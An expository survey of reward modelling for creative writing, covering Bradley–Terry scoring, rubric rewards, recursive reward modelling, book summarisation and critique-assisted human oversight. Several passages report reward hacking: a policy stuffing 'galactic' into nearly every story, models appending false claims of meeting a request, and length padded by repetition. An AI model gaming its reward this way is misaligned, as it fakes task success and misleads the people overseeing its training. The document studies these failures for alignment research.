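# Breaking a Reward Model into Parts That Can Be Checked, with Creative Writing as the Test

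## What a reward model is and why one would take it apart

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers use the score to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This method is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes as a way of solving problems that are hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a good short story, but most readers can read two stories and say which they prefer. RLHF uses such choices to train the reward model.

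A single score is convenient for training, but it is little help in working out what the policy is learning. A story may score well because its plot is coherent, because it is long, or because it contains a word that happened to be common in stories people liked. Researchers have therefore proposed splitting the reward into components, such as plot coherence or dialogue quality, that a person could inspect one at a time. Creative writing is a hard test of this idea because much of what readers value in a story is difficult to name.

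### From preferences to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label recording which one a reader preferred. To turn many such pairs into a scoring function, developers usually rely on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of response A to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry formula, in the form used by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, is

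$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter. Opening A reads, "The letter was addressed to a man eleven years drowned, and the postmark was Tuesday's." Opening B reads, "It was a stormy night and the lighthouse keeper was very surprised to get a letter." If the reward model gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 0.6, the difference is 1.2, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.77 that a reader prefers A. Adding ten points to both scores would not change that probability, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

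Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the choices readers actually made. The usual loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the reader's choice. If the reader preferred A, the loss is about 0.26 and the model changes little. If the reader preferred B, the loss is about 1.46, and training pushes the two scores towards each other, more than three times as strongly as it pushes them apart in the first case. Lambert explains that in most implementations the scorer is an ordinary language model with a small layer on top, called the head, which computes one number from the model's internal state at the end of the text.

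A reward model's score reflects whatever separates winners from losers in its training data, whether or not that feature is wanted. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley–Terry models on 43,827 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and other users vote on them. The story with more votes was labelled as the preferred one. The researchers kept a pair only if the more popular story had been posted later, so that extra time to collect votes could not explain its lead. In the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. When they skipped this last step in a trial with a small model, the model strongly favoured the longer story in most cases. The best model trained on the pruned data agreed with the human label on 78% of held-out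 pairs.

### From a score to a policy

Several algorithms can train a policy on such a score. Baldo and colleagues use a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score to get that response's advantage. For example, four openings with scores of 1.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 have an average of 0.9, so their advantages are +0.9, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.7. An update then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 responses per prompt.

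The scores in this procedure come without reasons. If the best-scoring opening is both vivid and long, the update reinforces both qualities, and only the scores of later responses can separate their effects.

### Three kinds of reward

The simplest design is the learned model described above, which gives one score. A second design gives the learned model several heads, one for each named quality, and combines their outputs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mentions one version with a gating layer, an extra network that sets how much each quality counts for a given prompt. It might give more weight to originality for a story prompt and to accuracy for a summary request.

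The other design replaces the purpose-built scorer with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses using a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria written in words, usually with weights. Rubrics come from educational assessment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how teachers long ago had to choose between one overall grade, separate grades for separate qualities, and checklists of yes-or-no items. Language-model developers now face the same choice.

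*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checklist form of reward, which is the total weight of the criteria a response satisfies divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Take a rubric for the lighthouse story with three criteria: the opening raises a question that the story answers (weight 3), the ending follows from earlier events (weight 3), and the speakers sound different from one another (weight 1). A story that meets the criteria for the opening and the speakers but not the ending earns 4/7, or about 0.57, and anyone can see that it lost the other 3/7 because of the ending.

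Rubric rewards have become a common way to train language models on tasks without a checkable answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists them as a standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, alongside human feedback and verifiable rewards (automatic checks such as comparing an answer with a known solution). Baldo and colleagues cite technical reports from the DeepSeek and Kimi teams as examples of their use. The early evidence comes mostly from fields where experts can say what a good answer must contain. Gunjal and colleagues worked in medicine and science. On a benchmark of clinical conversations, their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's unaided rating from 1 to 10, but this is weak evidence about how well rubrics work for fiction.

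Rubrics also have drawbacks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that they make the reward depend heavily on the quality of the judge. Baldo and colleagues add an objection that matters more for stories, which is that a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, while a model trained on preferences can pick up qualities that readers respond to but cannot name. On this view, splitting a reward into sentences makes it easier to inspect but may lose some of what made it useful. This objection seems hard to answer for fiction, where those unnamed qualities may be much of what readers respond to.

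### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a higher measured reward without producing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, when Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on the LitBench reward model, the policy's reward kept rising, but its score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end of training, almost every story the policy wrote contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

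The benchmark only estimates quality, so the four-point fall alone would be modest evidence. The spread of one word across unrelated stories is stronger evidence. Other groups have found more ordinary versions of the problem. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on human preferences often append long justifications of how well a text meets the request, even when the text does not meet it. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports that its writing reward model had a mild bias towards sophisticated-sounding terms, and that its policy sometimes met length requirements by repeating passages with slight alterations.

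The problem with "galactic" appears only across many stories written to different prompts. Someone who read a single space adventure from the trained policy might have no complaint. The problem would also have been hard to foresee from the reward model, which outputs a number without explanation. Much of the appeal of decomposition comes from cases like this, where people learn what a reward favours only after a policy has exploited it.

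### Why creative work is a hard case

In mathematics a program can compare an answer with the known solution, and in coding it can run tests. According to *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), many open-ended tasks have no such automatic check of overall quality, set several requirements at once, and allow many valid responses. Fiction fits this description closely, because two writers can answer the same prompt with equally good stories that have nothing in common, so there is no reference text to compare against.

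Competent readers also disagree. For *Beyond Correctness* (2025), researchers at ByteDance Seed and M-A-P collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts, screened them for grammar, factual errors and large differences in length, and had annotators with eight hours of training score them. Although the benchmark was meant to capture clear preferences, a pair entered the dataset if only two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

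Literary preferences follow some pattern. Fein and colleagues cite psychological research from 1982 in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose, and note that reading lists for graduate writing programmes overlap a great deal. Their own 78% would be impossible if votes on stories were random. It is uncertain how much of the pattern ordinary reward models capture. On the pairs in *Beyond Correctness*, four reward models that give a single score picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, close to chance. The researchers infer that such models mainly learn to detect errors.

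The two results are compatible because LitBench tested models on the kind of story they had been trained on, while *Beyond Correctness* tested models trained for other purposes, on texts with the obvious errors removed. The lower figure may also be unreliable, because two of the four models have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying mistake. Models that write out their reasoning before scoring did better, with an average of about 65% for the three models of that type over both English and Chinese. The much-quoted 81.8% is the result for one of those models on English texts.

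Decomposition is also difficult because the quality of a story may depend on how its parts fit together. A joke can save a funeral scene or ruin it, depending on what the previous page has established. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs, they found that the preferred stories often contained an unexpected twist or surprising humour, and that incoherence and bad grammar did not generally distinguish the rejected stories. A twist depends on the expectations that earlier pages set up, so someone who scores the ending alone cannot see it, and scoring the middle separately does not help. An informal reading of 50 pairs cannot establish how common such dependence is, but any scheme that adds up separate scores has to account for it.

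### The hope, and three claims inside it

Rubrics are attractive because they break evaluation into "interpretable, auditable components", as Shan and Shao (2026) write in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Recursive reward modelling trains AI assistants on simpler evaluation tasks so that they can help people with a harder one. Researchers also use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful features inside an existing reward model. The hope behind all three approaches is that if a reward is made of parts people can understand, they can check each part and so come to trust the whole.

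That sentence contains three claims, and the evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

The weakest is that the parts are readable. A person can understand what a criterion, or the label on a head or an internal feature, is supposed to mean. Reading is enough to establish this, and rubrics easily meet this standard.

A stronger claim is that each part measures the quality it is named for. A head labelled "originality" may respond to rare words, and a judge asked whether an ending follows from earlier events may accept one whose closing line merely mentions them. To check, someone has to vary the quality while holding the rest of the text steady and see whether the score changes with it. Human judges can have this problem too. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists with a shared, calibrated rubric still agreed poorly when they rated language models' responses.

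People care most about the claim that if each part of a reward model passes inspection, the whole is aligned, meaning that a policy trained to maximise the combined reward will produce what its developers intended. Inspecting each part separately cannot establish this, because it depends, among other things, on whether the parts together cover what readers value, whether the weights are right, and how the policy behaves when it is trained to raise the total.

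Suppose developers had trained the "galactic" policy on a rubric that scored each story for coherence, vividness and originality, and a careful judge had applied all three criteria correctly. A well-made space adventure could deserve full marks, and so could the next thousand. The scores would not show that the policy had stopped writing about anything else.

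## Splitting the evaluation of a long work among assistants

A person can read a short story and score it against a rubric in a few minutes. A novel takes many hours to read, and a developer training a policy to write novels would need thousands of such readings. To address this problem, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help with the judging.

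### How the recursion works

The procedure starts by training agent 1 (each agent is a policy) with an ordinary reward model. Agent 1 then helps people evaluate the outputs of agent 2 by summarizing text, looking up information or solving small problems they give it. Their better-informed feedback trains the reward model for agent 2, and agent 2 can later help them evaluate agent 3. With each round, people leave more of the detailed evaluation to assistants.

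Leike and colleagues use a fantasy novel as an example. To reward an agent for writing a good one, somebody would have to read each attempt to the end. Under their scheme, assistants summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, summarise how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user draws on these reports to judge the novel. People train each assistant with reward modelling too, by giving feedback on its plot summaries or grammar reports. The researchers call each of these tasks strictly simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires writing much less text. They think most educated people could do them.

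The scheme divides only the evaluation among assistants. One agent still writes the entire novel and can give it any structure, but the person judging it sees much of that structure through other agents' reports.

A simpler task can still require reading the whole book. A report on character development does, even if it fills only a page. Anyone who wants to check the report must read the book too, trust another assistant, or split the task again.

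### Is judging a novel easier than writing one?

The proposal assumes that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough from data, even where nobody can define it. It also assumes that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as working it out. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation.

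They support the claim about evaluation with an analogy from the theory of computation. Suppose someone wants a round trip through a network of towns that visits every town exactly once. The known methods for finding such a route can take exponentially longer as the number of towns grows, but anyone can check a given route quickly by ticking off the towns. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly make up the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that some of them can't be solved quickly.

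In ordinary reward modelling, the agent looks for an output $x$ that passes the user's check $\varphi$. An assistant adds a response $y$ to that output:

$$\exists x\; \varphi(x) \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x,y)$$

Here $x$ could be a novel and $y$ the most serious weakness the assistant can find in it. The user decides whether the weakness is real and whether the novel passes despite it. The writing agent succeeds only if its novel would pass no matter which weakness the assistant named. More assistants add more alternations of "there is" and "for every", which is why Leike and colleagues suggest that the method could cover a very broad range of tasks. The analogy is loose because training does not find the best possible novel or the most damaging objection to it.

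Fiction also lacks the checking procedure that makes the analogy persuasive. That procedure gives everyone the same answer about a route, but a novel can be judged only by its readers.

The assumption looks safest if "easier" means less work. Most novels take months or years to write, while people took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021). Reading at that speed is still far too slow for training. Leike's later essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* describes about 50,000 human comparisons as a moderate amount of feedback for a model the size of GPT-3. If each comparison involved two unread novels, the reading alone would take 1.2 million hours.

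Less work does not guarantee a reliable verdict either. For *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), assessors with backgrounds in narrative analysis read 36 complete stories, two assessors to a story, and marked which of 19 kinds of consistency error each story contained. They agreed on 98.4% of the 684 decisions, but almost always that an error was absent. At least one assessor reported an error in 18 cases, and both did in only seven. Consistency is one of the more factual things to check in a story, so judgements of theme or originality are unlikely to be more reliable.

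### Asking one agent what another left out

Users also have to decide which tasks to give the assistants. The list needs to be complete, because if nobody assesses some aspect of the work, the new agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a way to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits.

Suppose a user asks for a comic fantasy novel, and an agent proposes separate checks on plot, grammar, character and prose. Another agent might object that none of these checks tests whether the book is funny. The user can easily see that the objection is fair and add a check for humour. Leike and colleagues also say that feedback on the proposed division could instead come from later real-world outcomes, which for a novel might include whether readers finished it.

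This arrangement should work well when a user can recognise an omission as soon as an agent names it. It helps less with qualities that readers respond to but cannot put into words, and the main objection to rubrics for fiction was that they miss these same qualities. An agent might still detect such a quality, but would have to describe it in terms the user could assess.

### The book summarisation experiment

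Wu and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early large test of these ideas. They trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise whole books, mostly novels, although the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). A fixed program cut each book into about 200 sections of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each section in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries, and the model summarised those. The process usually continued for two more rounds, until a single summary covered the book. At each step the model also received earlier summaries from the same level, for context on the story so far.

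People supplied the training signal at individual points in this tree, without needing to have read the book. They wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries by the model, and a reward model was trained on the comparisons. Reading and summarising a whole book took more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks.

The experiment differs from the fantasy novel scheme because it splits the summarising as well as the evaluation. Wu and colleagues consider it a form of recursive reward modelling if one treats the lower-level summaries as help for the person who judges the higher-level ones.

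The researchers' final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, ratings that labellers also sometimes gave to human summaries, but on average the human summaries were clearly better. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the individual steps because mistakes near the bottom of the tree carried upwards.

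Some mistakes happened because the model read sections separately. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage".

The evaluation could not easily catch this at higher levels, because Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. If that text included a marriage proposal, a labeller following the instructions would have been right to approve a chapter summary that included one. The researchers would have liked labellers to consult the book when the inputs were confusing, but decided against it because of the models' short context and the extra work involved.

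A fixed split can also discard a detail before anyone knows it matters. Wu and colleagues give the example of a mystery, where an early detail may look trivial until a late chapter reveals its importance. They also describe love or resentment that builds through small moments across a whole book, each too minor to enter a chapter summary. Labellers reported that the summaries often confused characters, listed events without connecting them and missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Non-fiction still did better than fiction. Six of the 40 books were non-fiction, and they took five of the seven highest average ratings. Six books are weak evidence, but the pattern fits what the labellers described.

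The tree made some errors easier to trace than if a model had summarized the whole book in one step. A person could follow an isolated fact in a summary down through the levels to the passage it came from.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

An assistant can also read the same text as the evaluator and point out faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a passage. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

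Labellers who saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. To test whether the longer lists reflected better judgement, the researchers also had people write summaries that contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Assisted labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers. The writers of these summaries accepted about the same share of critiques as valid in both conditions (71% with assistance and 73% without), which suggests that labellers were not simply approving whatever the model offered. Assistance also lowered labellers' average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

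Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* calls this a surprisingly strong result, given that the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. The result made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modelling.

The task was very different from judging a novel, because the passages were under 4,000 tokens and a labeller could settle most disputes by rereading the passage. Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can detect flaws they do not explain in their critiques, and no clear evidence that this gap was smaller in larger models. A model that can tell that a chapter is dull but cannot explain why may be useful for scoring, but it gives a human evaluator no explanation to check.

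### What later studies changed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give more reason to doubt that help with finding flaws leads to better overall verdicts. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge answers from a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually right. In one study, some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. In the other, some received the model's guidance on how to verify its claims online. Neither form of help gave an overall advantage, although reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Online research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the incorrect ones.

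Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. This advantage will shrink as models improve, so the earlier success may not last.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a more favourable result. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance examination, a small model answered 46% correctly. People reached 53% when they critiqued its answers and 56% when they critiqued critiques of those answers. Examination questions have correct answers, so it is unclear whether critiques of critiques would help in evaluating a novel.

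Peer review is closer to literary judgement, and Leike and colleagues used it as another of their examples. In a small feasibility study for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference submission with the help of one AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range may reflect anchoring, in which people stay close to the first opinion they see, though four ratings are too few to establish this. The risk matters for fiction because the most useful thing to know about a book may be that some readers love it and others hate it.

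The same study also had a model infer ratings from the original reviewers' written critiques, and the model gave 6, 8, 6 and 8. The model may have misread the critiques, or the reviewers may have left out part of what decided their scores. If reviewers leave things out, an assistant's written report could omit the same kind of information.

One defence against anchoring is to show reviewers the AI's assessment only after they have completed their own. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, does this and also withholds the supporting passages until then. For a novel, however, reviewers would have to do the 12 hours of reading that the assistant was meant to save them.

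None of these experiments gave people AI help with judging a whole novel. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, studied whole novels, but used only models as judges. They collected 600 recent books averaging 121,000 tokens and compared the models' scores for 150 of them with average Goodreads ratings. The table gives their results for GPT-4o as Kendall correlations, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

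| How the model judged the book | Correlation with readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Scored each chapter, with a summary of earlier chapters, and averaged the scores | 0.15 |
| Scored a plot summary, character analysis and excerpts | 0.13 |
| Revised a running assessment after each chapter | 0.11 |
| Scored the whole text in one pass (only books that fitted) | 0.06 |

Splitting the book seems to have helped, but every correlation is low. A small model that Yang and Jin trained on 176,000 reader reviews reached a higher correlation, 0.28, which suggests that the commercial models did poorly partly because they lacked information about what these readers liked. The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be much better at evaluating a whole novel in one pass.

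### An evaluation tree for a twenty-chapter novel

Suppose a policy has turned the lighthouse story into a twenty-chapter novel. In chapter 1, the keeper receives a letter addressed to a man who drowned eleven years earlier. In chapter 3, he signs for a delivery of coal with his left hand. In chapter 17, his sister sees that the letter's ink is smeared the way a left-handed writer would smear it, and the reader learns that the keeper wrote the letter himself. Throughout the book, he lights the lamp a little later each night.

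The top of the evaluation tree is the question of how good the novel is. The branches below it cover separate qualities, and at the bottom each assistant has a single chapter. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) uses a similar hierarchy for LLM judges, who assess rhythm and clarity in sentences, conflict and endings in chapters, and consistency, theme and character arcs in the whole story. For the lighthouse novel, the tree might look like this:

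| Judgement | Text the assistant needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and rhythm | A few sentences | The description of the storm reads smoothly |
| Dialogue in a scene | One chapter | The keeper and the boatman sound different |
| Continuity | Every chapter that mentions the fact | The man has been dead for eleven years each time |
| Foreshadowing | The revelation and all earlier chapters | The left hand in chapter 3 prepares for chapter 17 |
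| Pacing | All twenty chapters in order | Chapter 9 is quiet |
| Theme | The whole book | The lamp comes on later and later |

A person can check the judgements about sentences and dialogue by reading one chapter, which would take a little over half an hour in a 20-chapter book that takes 12 hours to read. Checking continuity requires more than one chapter, but assistants can still divide the work. Nobody has to read all 190 pairs of chapters side by side, because assistants can list the facts in each chapter and compare the lists. Continuity checks are worth having, since *Lost in Stories* (2026) cites evidence that generated stories become less coherent as they get longer.

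Foreshadowing is harder to judge from reports on separate chapters. A reasonable summary of chapter 3 might be that the keeper takes in coal and quarrels with the boatman about the price. An assistant that had only such summaries would report that the revelation in chapter 17 was not foreshadowed, and the evaluator would mark down a twist that the writer had prepared. *From Personas to Plot* evaluates at chapter level whether a chapter is necessary, and a judge that had read only chapter 3 might well make the opposite mistake and recommend cutting the coal.

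Searching backwards from the revelation could correct both errors. After an assistant reads chapter 17, it can ask another to search the earlier chapters for signs that the keeper is left-handed. The answer is one sentence in chapter 3, which a person can check in a minute.

Pacing depends on the order of chapters. The quiet chapter 9 may be a welcome rest after an eventful chapter, or it may be the third dull chapter in a row. Assistants could record how much happens in each chapter and then compare the twenty records. *HoWToBench* (2026), a writing benchmark, includes among its fiction criteria whether the way events unfold creates tension, and treats pacing as especially important in longer works. Counting events would not show whether there is tension, because a reader desperate to know who wrote the letter may be glad of a slow chapter that makes them wait.

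The lamp is the hardest case because in any one chapter the keeper lights it only a few minutes later than before, and an assistant reporting on that chapter would have no reason to mention it. All twenty reports could be accurate without any of them revealing that he is slowly giving up his post. An assistant could search for the lighting times, but only if someone already suspected that they mattered. To notice the pattern, a person or a model would probably have to read all the chapters.

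## Writing the criteria for creative work

Each row in the lighthouse novel's evaluation tree depends on a criterion that somebody has to write before an assistant or an LLM judge can apply it. A bad criterion does damage even when the judge applies it perfectly. If the criterion is that every chapter should end on a cliffhanger, a careful judge will mark down the quiet chapter 9, and a policy trained on the scores will learn not to write chapters like it.

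### Who writes the criteria, and when

Developers have to decide who writes the criteria, whether each prompt gets its own list, and whether the writer of the list sees any responses first.

Experts can write precise criteria, but the work is slow. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested their rubric-scoring software on a benchmark of 65 research questions. Experienced AI researchers had written 931 yes-or-no criteria for these questions, about 14 per question. At that rate, a training set of 19,000 prompts would need more than 270,000 criteria. A language model can write that many, but in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn that model-written criteria may be generic, overlap or favour the worse response. They add that experts' lists can leave things out.

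Model-written criteria can still be useful. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) had several language models draft texts and revise them up to four times using rubric-based feedback. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the writer, a separate critic model gave the revised texts 0.855 out of 1 with a rubric written by the model Kimi-K2, and 0.824 with a human-curated rubric. When LongCat-Flash-Chat was the writer, the texts revised with human-curated rubrics scored highest. Because a model did the final scoring, the experiment cannot establish which texts readers would have preferred.

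A fixed list of criteria is easier to inspect than a separate list for each prompt, because a person has to read it only once. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five criteria for every story: coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance. These broad criteria suit some prompts badly. Fein and colleagues print a LitBench prompt for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist ending, where characterisation can hardly matter as much as in a novel. A list made for that prompt could include "the last sentence changes the meaning of the first".

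A criterion helps to rank responses only if they differ on it, so it matters whether people write the criteria before or after reading the responses. Someone who writes criteria for the lighthouse prompt before reading any stories might include "the main character is a lighthouse keeper", which almost every story will satisfy. After reading eight stories, they may notice that only two explain the letter and turn that into a criterion. But criteria written this way may describe incidental features of those eight stories, such as stylistic quirks.

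### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

In February 2026, Shen and colleagues at Meta published Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). In this method, a language model writes yes-or-no criteria for a prompt and keeps splitting the ones that too many responses satisfy.

In the first step, a language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes an initial list of criteria. For the lighthouse prompt, one criterion might be "the letter changes what the keeper does". In the main experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote four of the samples.

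A judge then checks every criterion against all eight responses. If more than two satisfy a criterion, RRD treats it as too coarse, because a criterion that many distinct responses satisfy doesn't capture how they differ. The language model then writes two narrower ones. For example, if the letter changes the keeper's behaviour in six of the eight stories, the model might propose "the keeper breaks a rule of his job because of the letter" and "the keeper hides the letter from another character".

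Every proposed criterion has to pass two filters. The first discards any criterion that favours outputs from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over those from a stronger one, GPT-4o. The second removes duplicates by having a language model reject a proposal if an existing criterion already covers at least 70% of its meaning. A similar check rejects proposals that contradict an existing criterion.

RRD keeps splitting and filtering criteria until the filters have rejected 15 proposals, which suggests that the model is running out of new criteria. On one benchmark, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds. RRD then sets weights so that correlated criteria do not dominate the total.

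The splitting rule favours criteria that few responses satisfy, whether or not those criteria matter. Most competent stories have an ending that follows from earlier events, and stories without one are usually worse. But if three of the eight samples had such an ending, RRD would split the criterion into new ones that describe smaller differences among those samples.

Shen and colleagues print no example rubric for fiction, but they do print one for persuasive writing. The user wants an email that sells a service for speeding up websites, and wants it as short as possible. The first list has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final list has 30. It still includes concision, but also a metaphor or story, industry case studies, statistics, named technologies and an outline of how the service works. No short email could satisfy them all, so a policy trained on this rubric might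 get a higher reward by ignoring the user's main instruction.

A request for an essay about monkeys gets 33 criteria, two of which concern the influence of monkeys on visual art, music and dance. The duplicate filter should have removed one of them. For a trick question about how many apples are left, the final list includes credit for "a creative interpretation of the scenario". These are only a handful of examples, but they suggest that a method designed to find more criteria can produce too many when a prompt needs only a few.

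### What the benchmark results measure

Shen and colleagues tested the method by having a judge choose the better of two responses. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when GPT-4o both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses.

| What the judge used | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Rubric written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
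| RRD with equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| RRD with its own weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

The JudgeBench set contains 350 pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so the rise from 55.6% to 73.3% is not evidence about fiction. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) is somewhat more relevant because it contains 10,200 of people's preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. But it covers general chatbot use, and the gain over using no rubric is much smaller, at 6.6 points.

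The rubric written from the prompt alone did worse than chance on JudgeBench. Shen and colleagues suggest that generic criteria add noise or distract the judge. Ties may also have contributed, since a response wins only if its score is higher, and two answers can easily satisfy the same generic criteria.

On JudgeBench, most of the recovery came from letting the model see sample responses, which raised accuracy by 23.9 points. The rest of RRD added 6.5 points, or about 23 of the 350 pairs. On PPE, a rubric based on sample responses was still slightly worse than no rubric, and rubrics helped only with the full procedure of splitting and filtering. The PPE result is therefore better support for the recursive part of the method.

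Accuracy also depended heavily on which model wrote the samples. On JudgeBench, it fell from 73.3% to 62.3% when GPT-4o wrote all eight, but only to 72.4% when Gemini did. Shen and colleagues think the model that writes the criteria benefits from seeing another strong model's way of reasoning. If the same holds for fiction, a developer would want samples from very different writers, because eight similar stories give the model little to compare.

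Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics to train small policies. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, a four-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 77.9% to 82.8% with RRD, and to 79.2% with ordinary rubrics written from samples. This is evidence that better criteria can improve training, though again not for stories.

### Does the stronger model write better stories?

The filter that compares GPT-4o with Llama 3 8B is based on the assumption that a good criterion will not favour the weaker model. Shen and colleagues call it a conservative sanity check and do not claim that the stronger model's output is better by definition. They warn that the filter can fail in areas where people prefer caution, brevity or honesty about uncertainty. They recommend switching it off in those areas or checking criteria against several strong models.

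Fiction probably belongs on that list. GPT-4o may well write better stories than Llama 3 8B overall, but the filter acts on one criterion at a time. If GPT-4o tends to explain its characters' emotions, clumsier stories from Llama 3 8B could more often satisfy the criterion "the story never states outright what the keeper feels", and the filter would remove that criterion. The remaining criteria could not steer a policy away from any bad habit that is stronger in GPT-4o than in Llama 3 8B. The removed criteria are some of the most useful ones for a developer who hopes to train a better writer than GPT-4o.

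Professional authors could replace the stronger model, but a similar comparison has caused problems. When Xia and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer human stories to model-written ones, it learned very quickly and then performed poorly. They attribute this to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two kinds of text. A filter based on the same contrast might keep criteria that only distinguish human writing from model writing.

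As an alternative, the researchers had two language models continue the same story, but showed only one of them the author's real continuation. They assumed that this model's version was the better one. This method removes some of the surface differences while keeping some of the author's ideas. The researchers checked their assumption on only 20 pairs, so it needs more testing, but the method seems a more promising basis for a fiction filter than model size.

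### Expert tests of creative writing

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to turn literary judgement into a checklist. It adapted the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, which psychologists use to measure creativity in people, into 14 yes-or-no tests for finished stories. The tests are grouped under Torrance's four headings of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten expert writers applied the tests to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models.

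According to Xia and colleagues' summary of the result, the model-written stories were three to ten times less likely to pass the experts' evaluation. Chakrabarty and colleagues also had language models apply the tests, and no model's verdicts correlated positively with the experts'. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, so both results may be out of date. The second is still a useful warning that a model may not be able to replace experts in applying a checklist, even if the checklist works for them.

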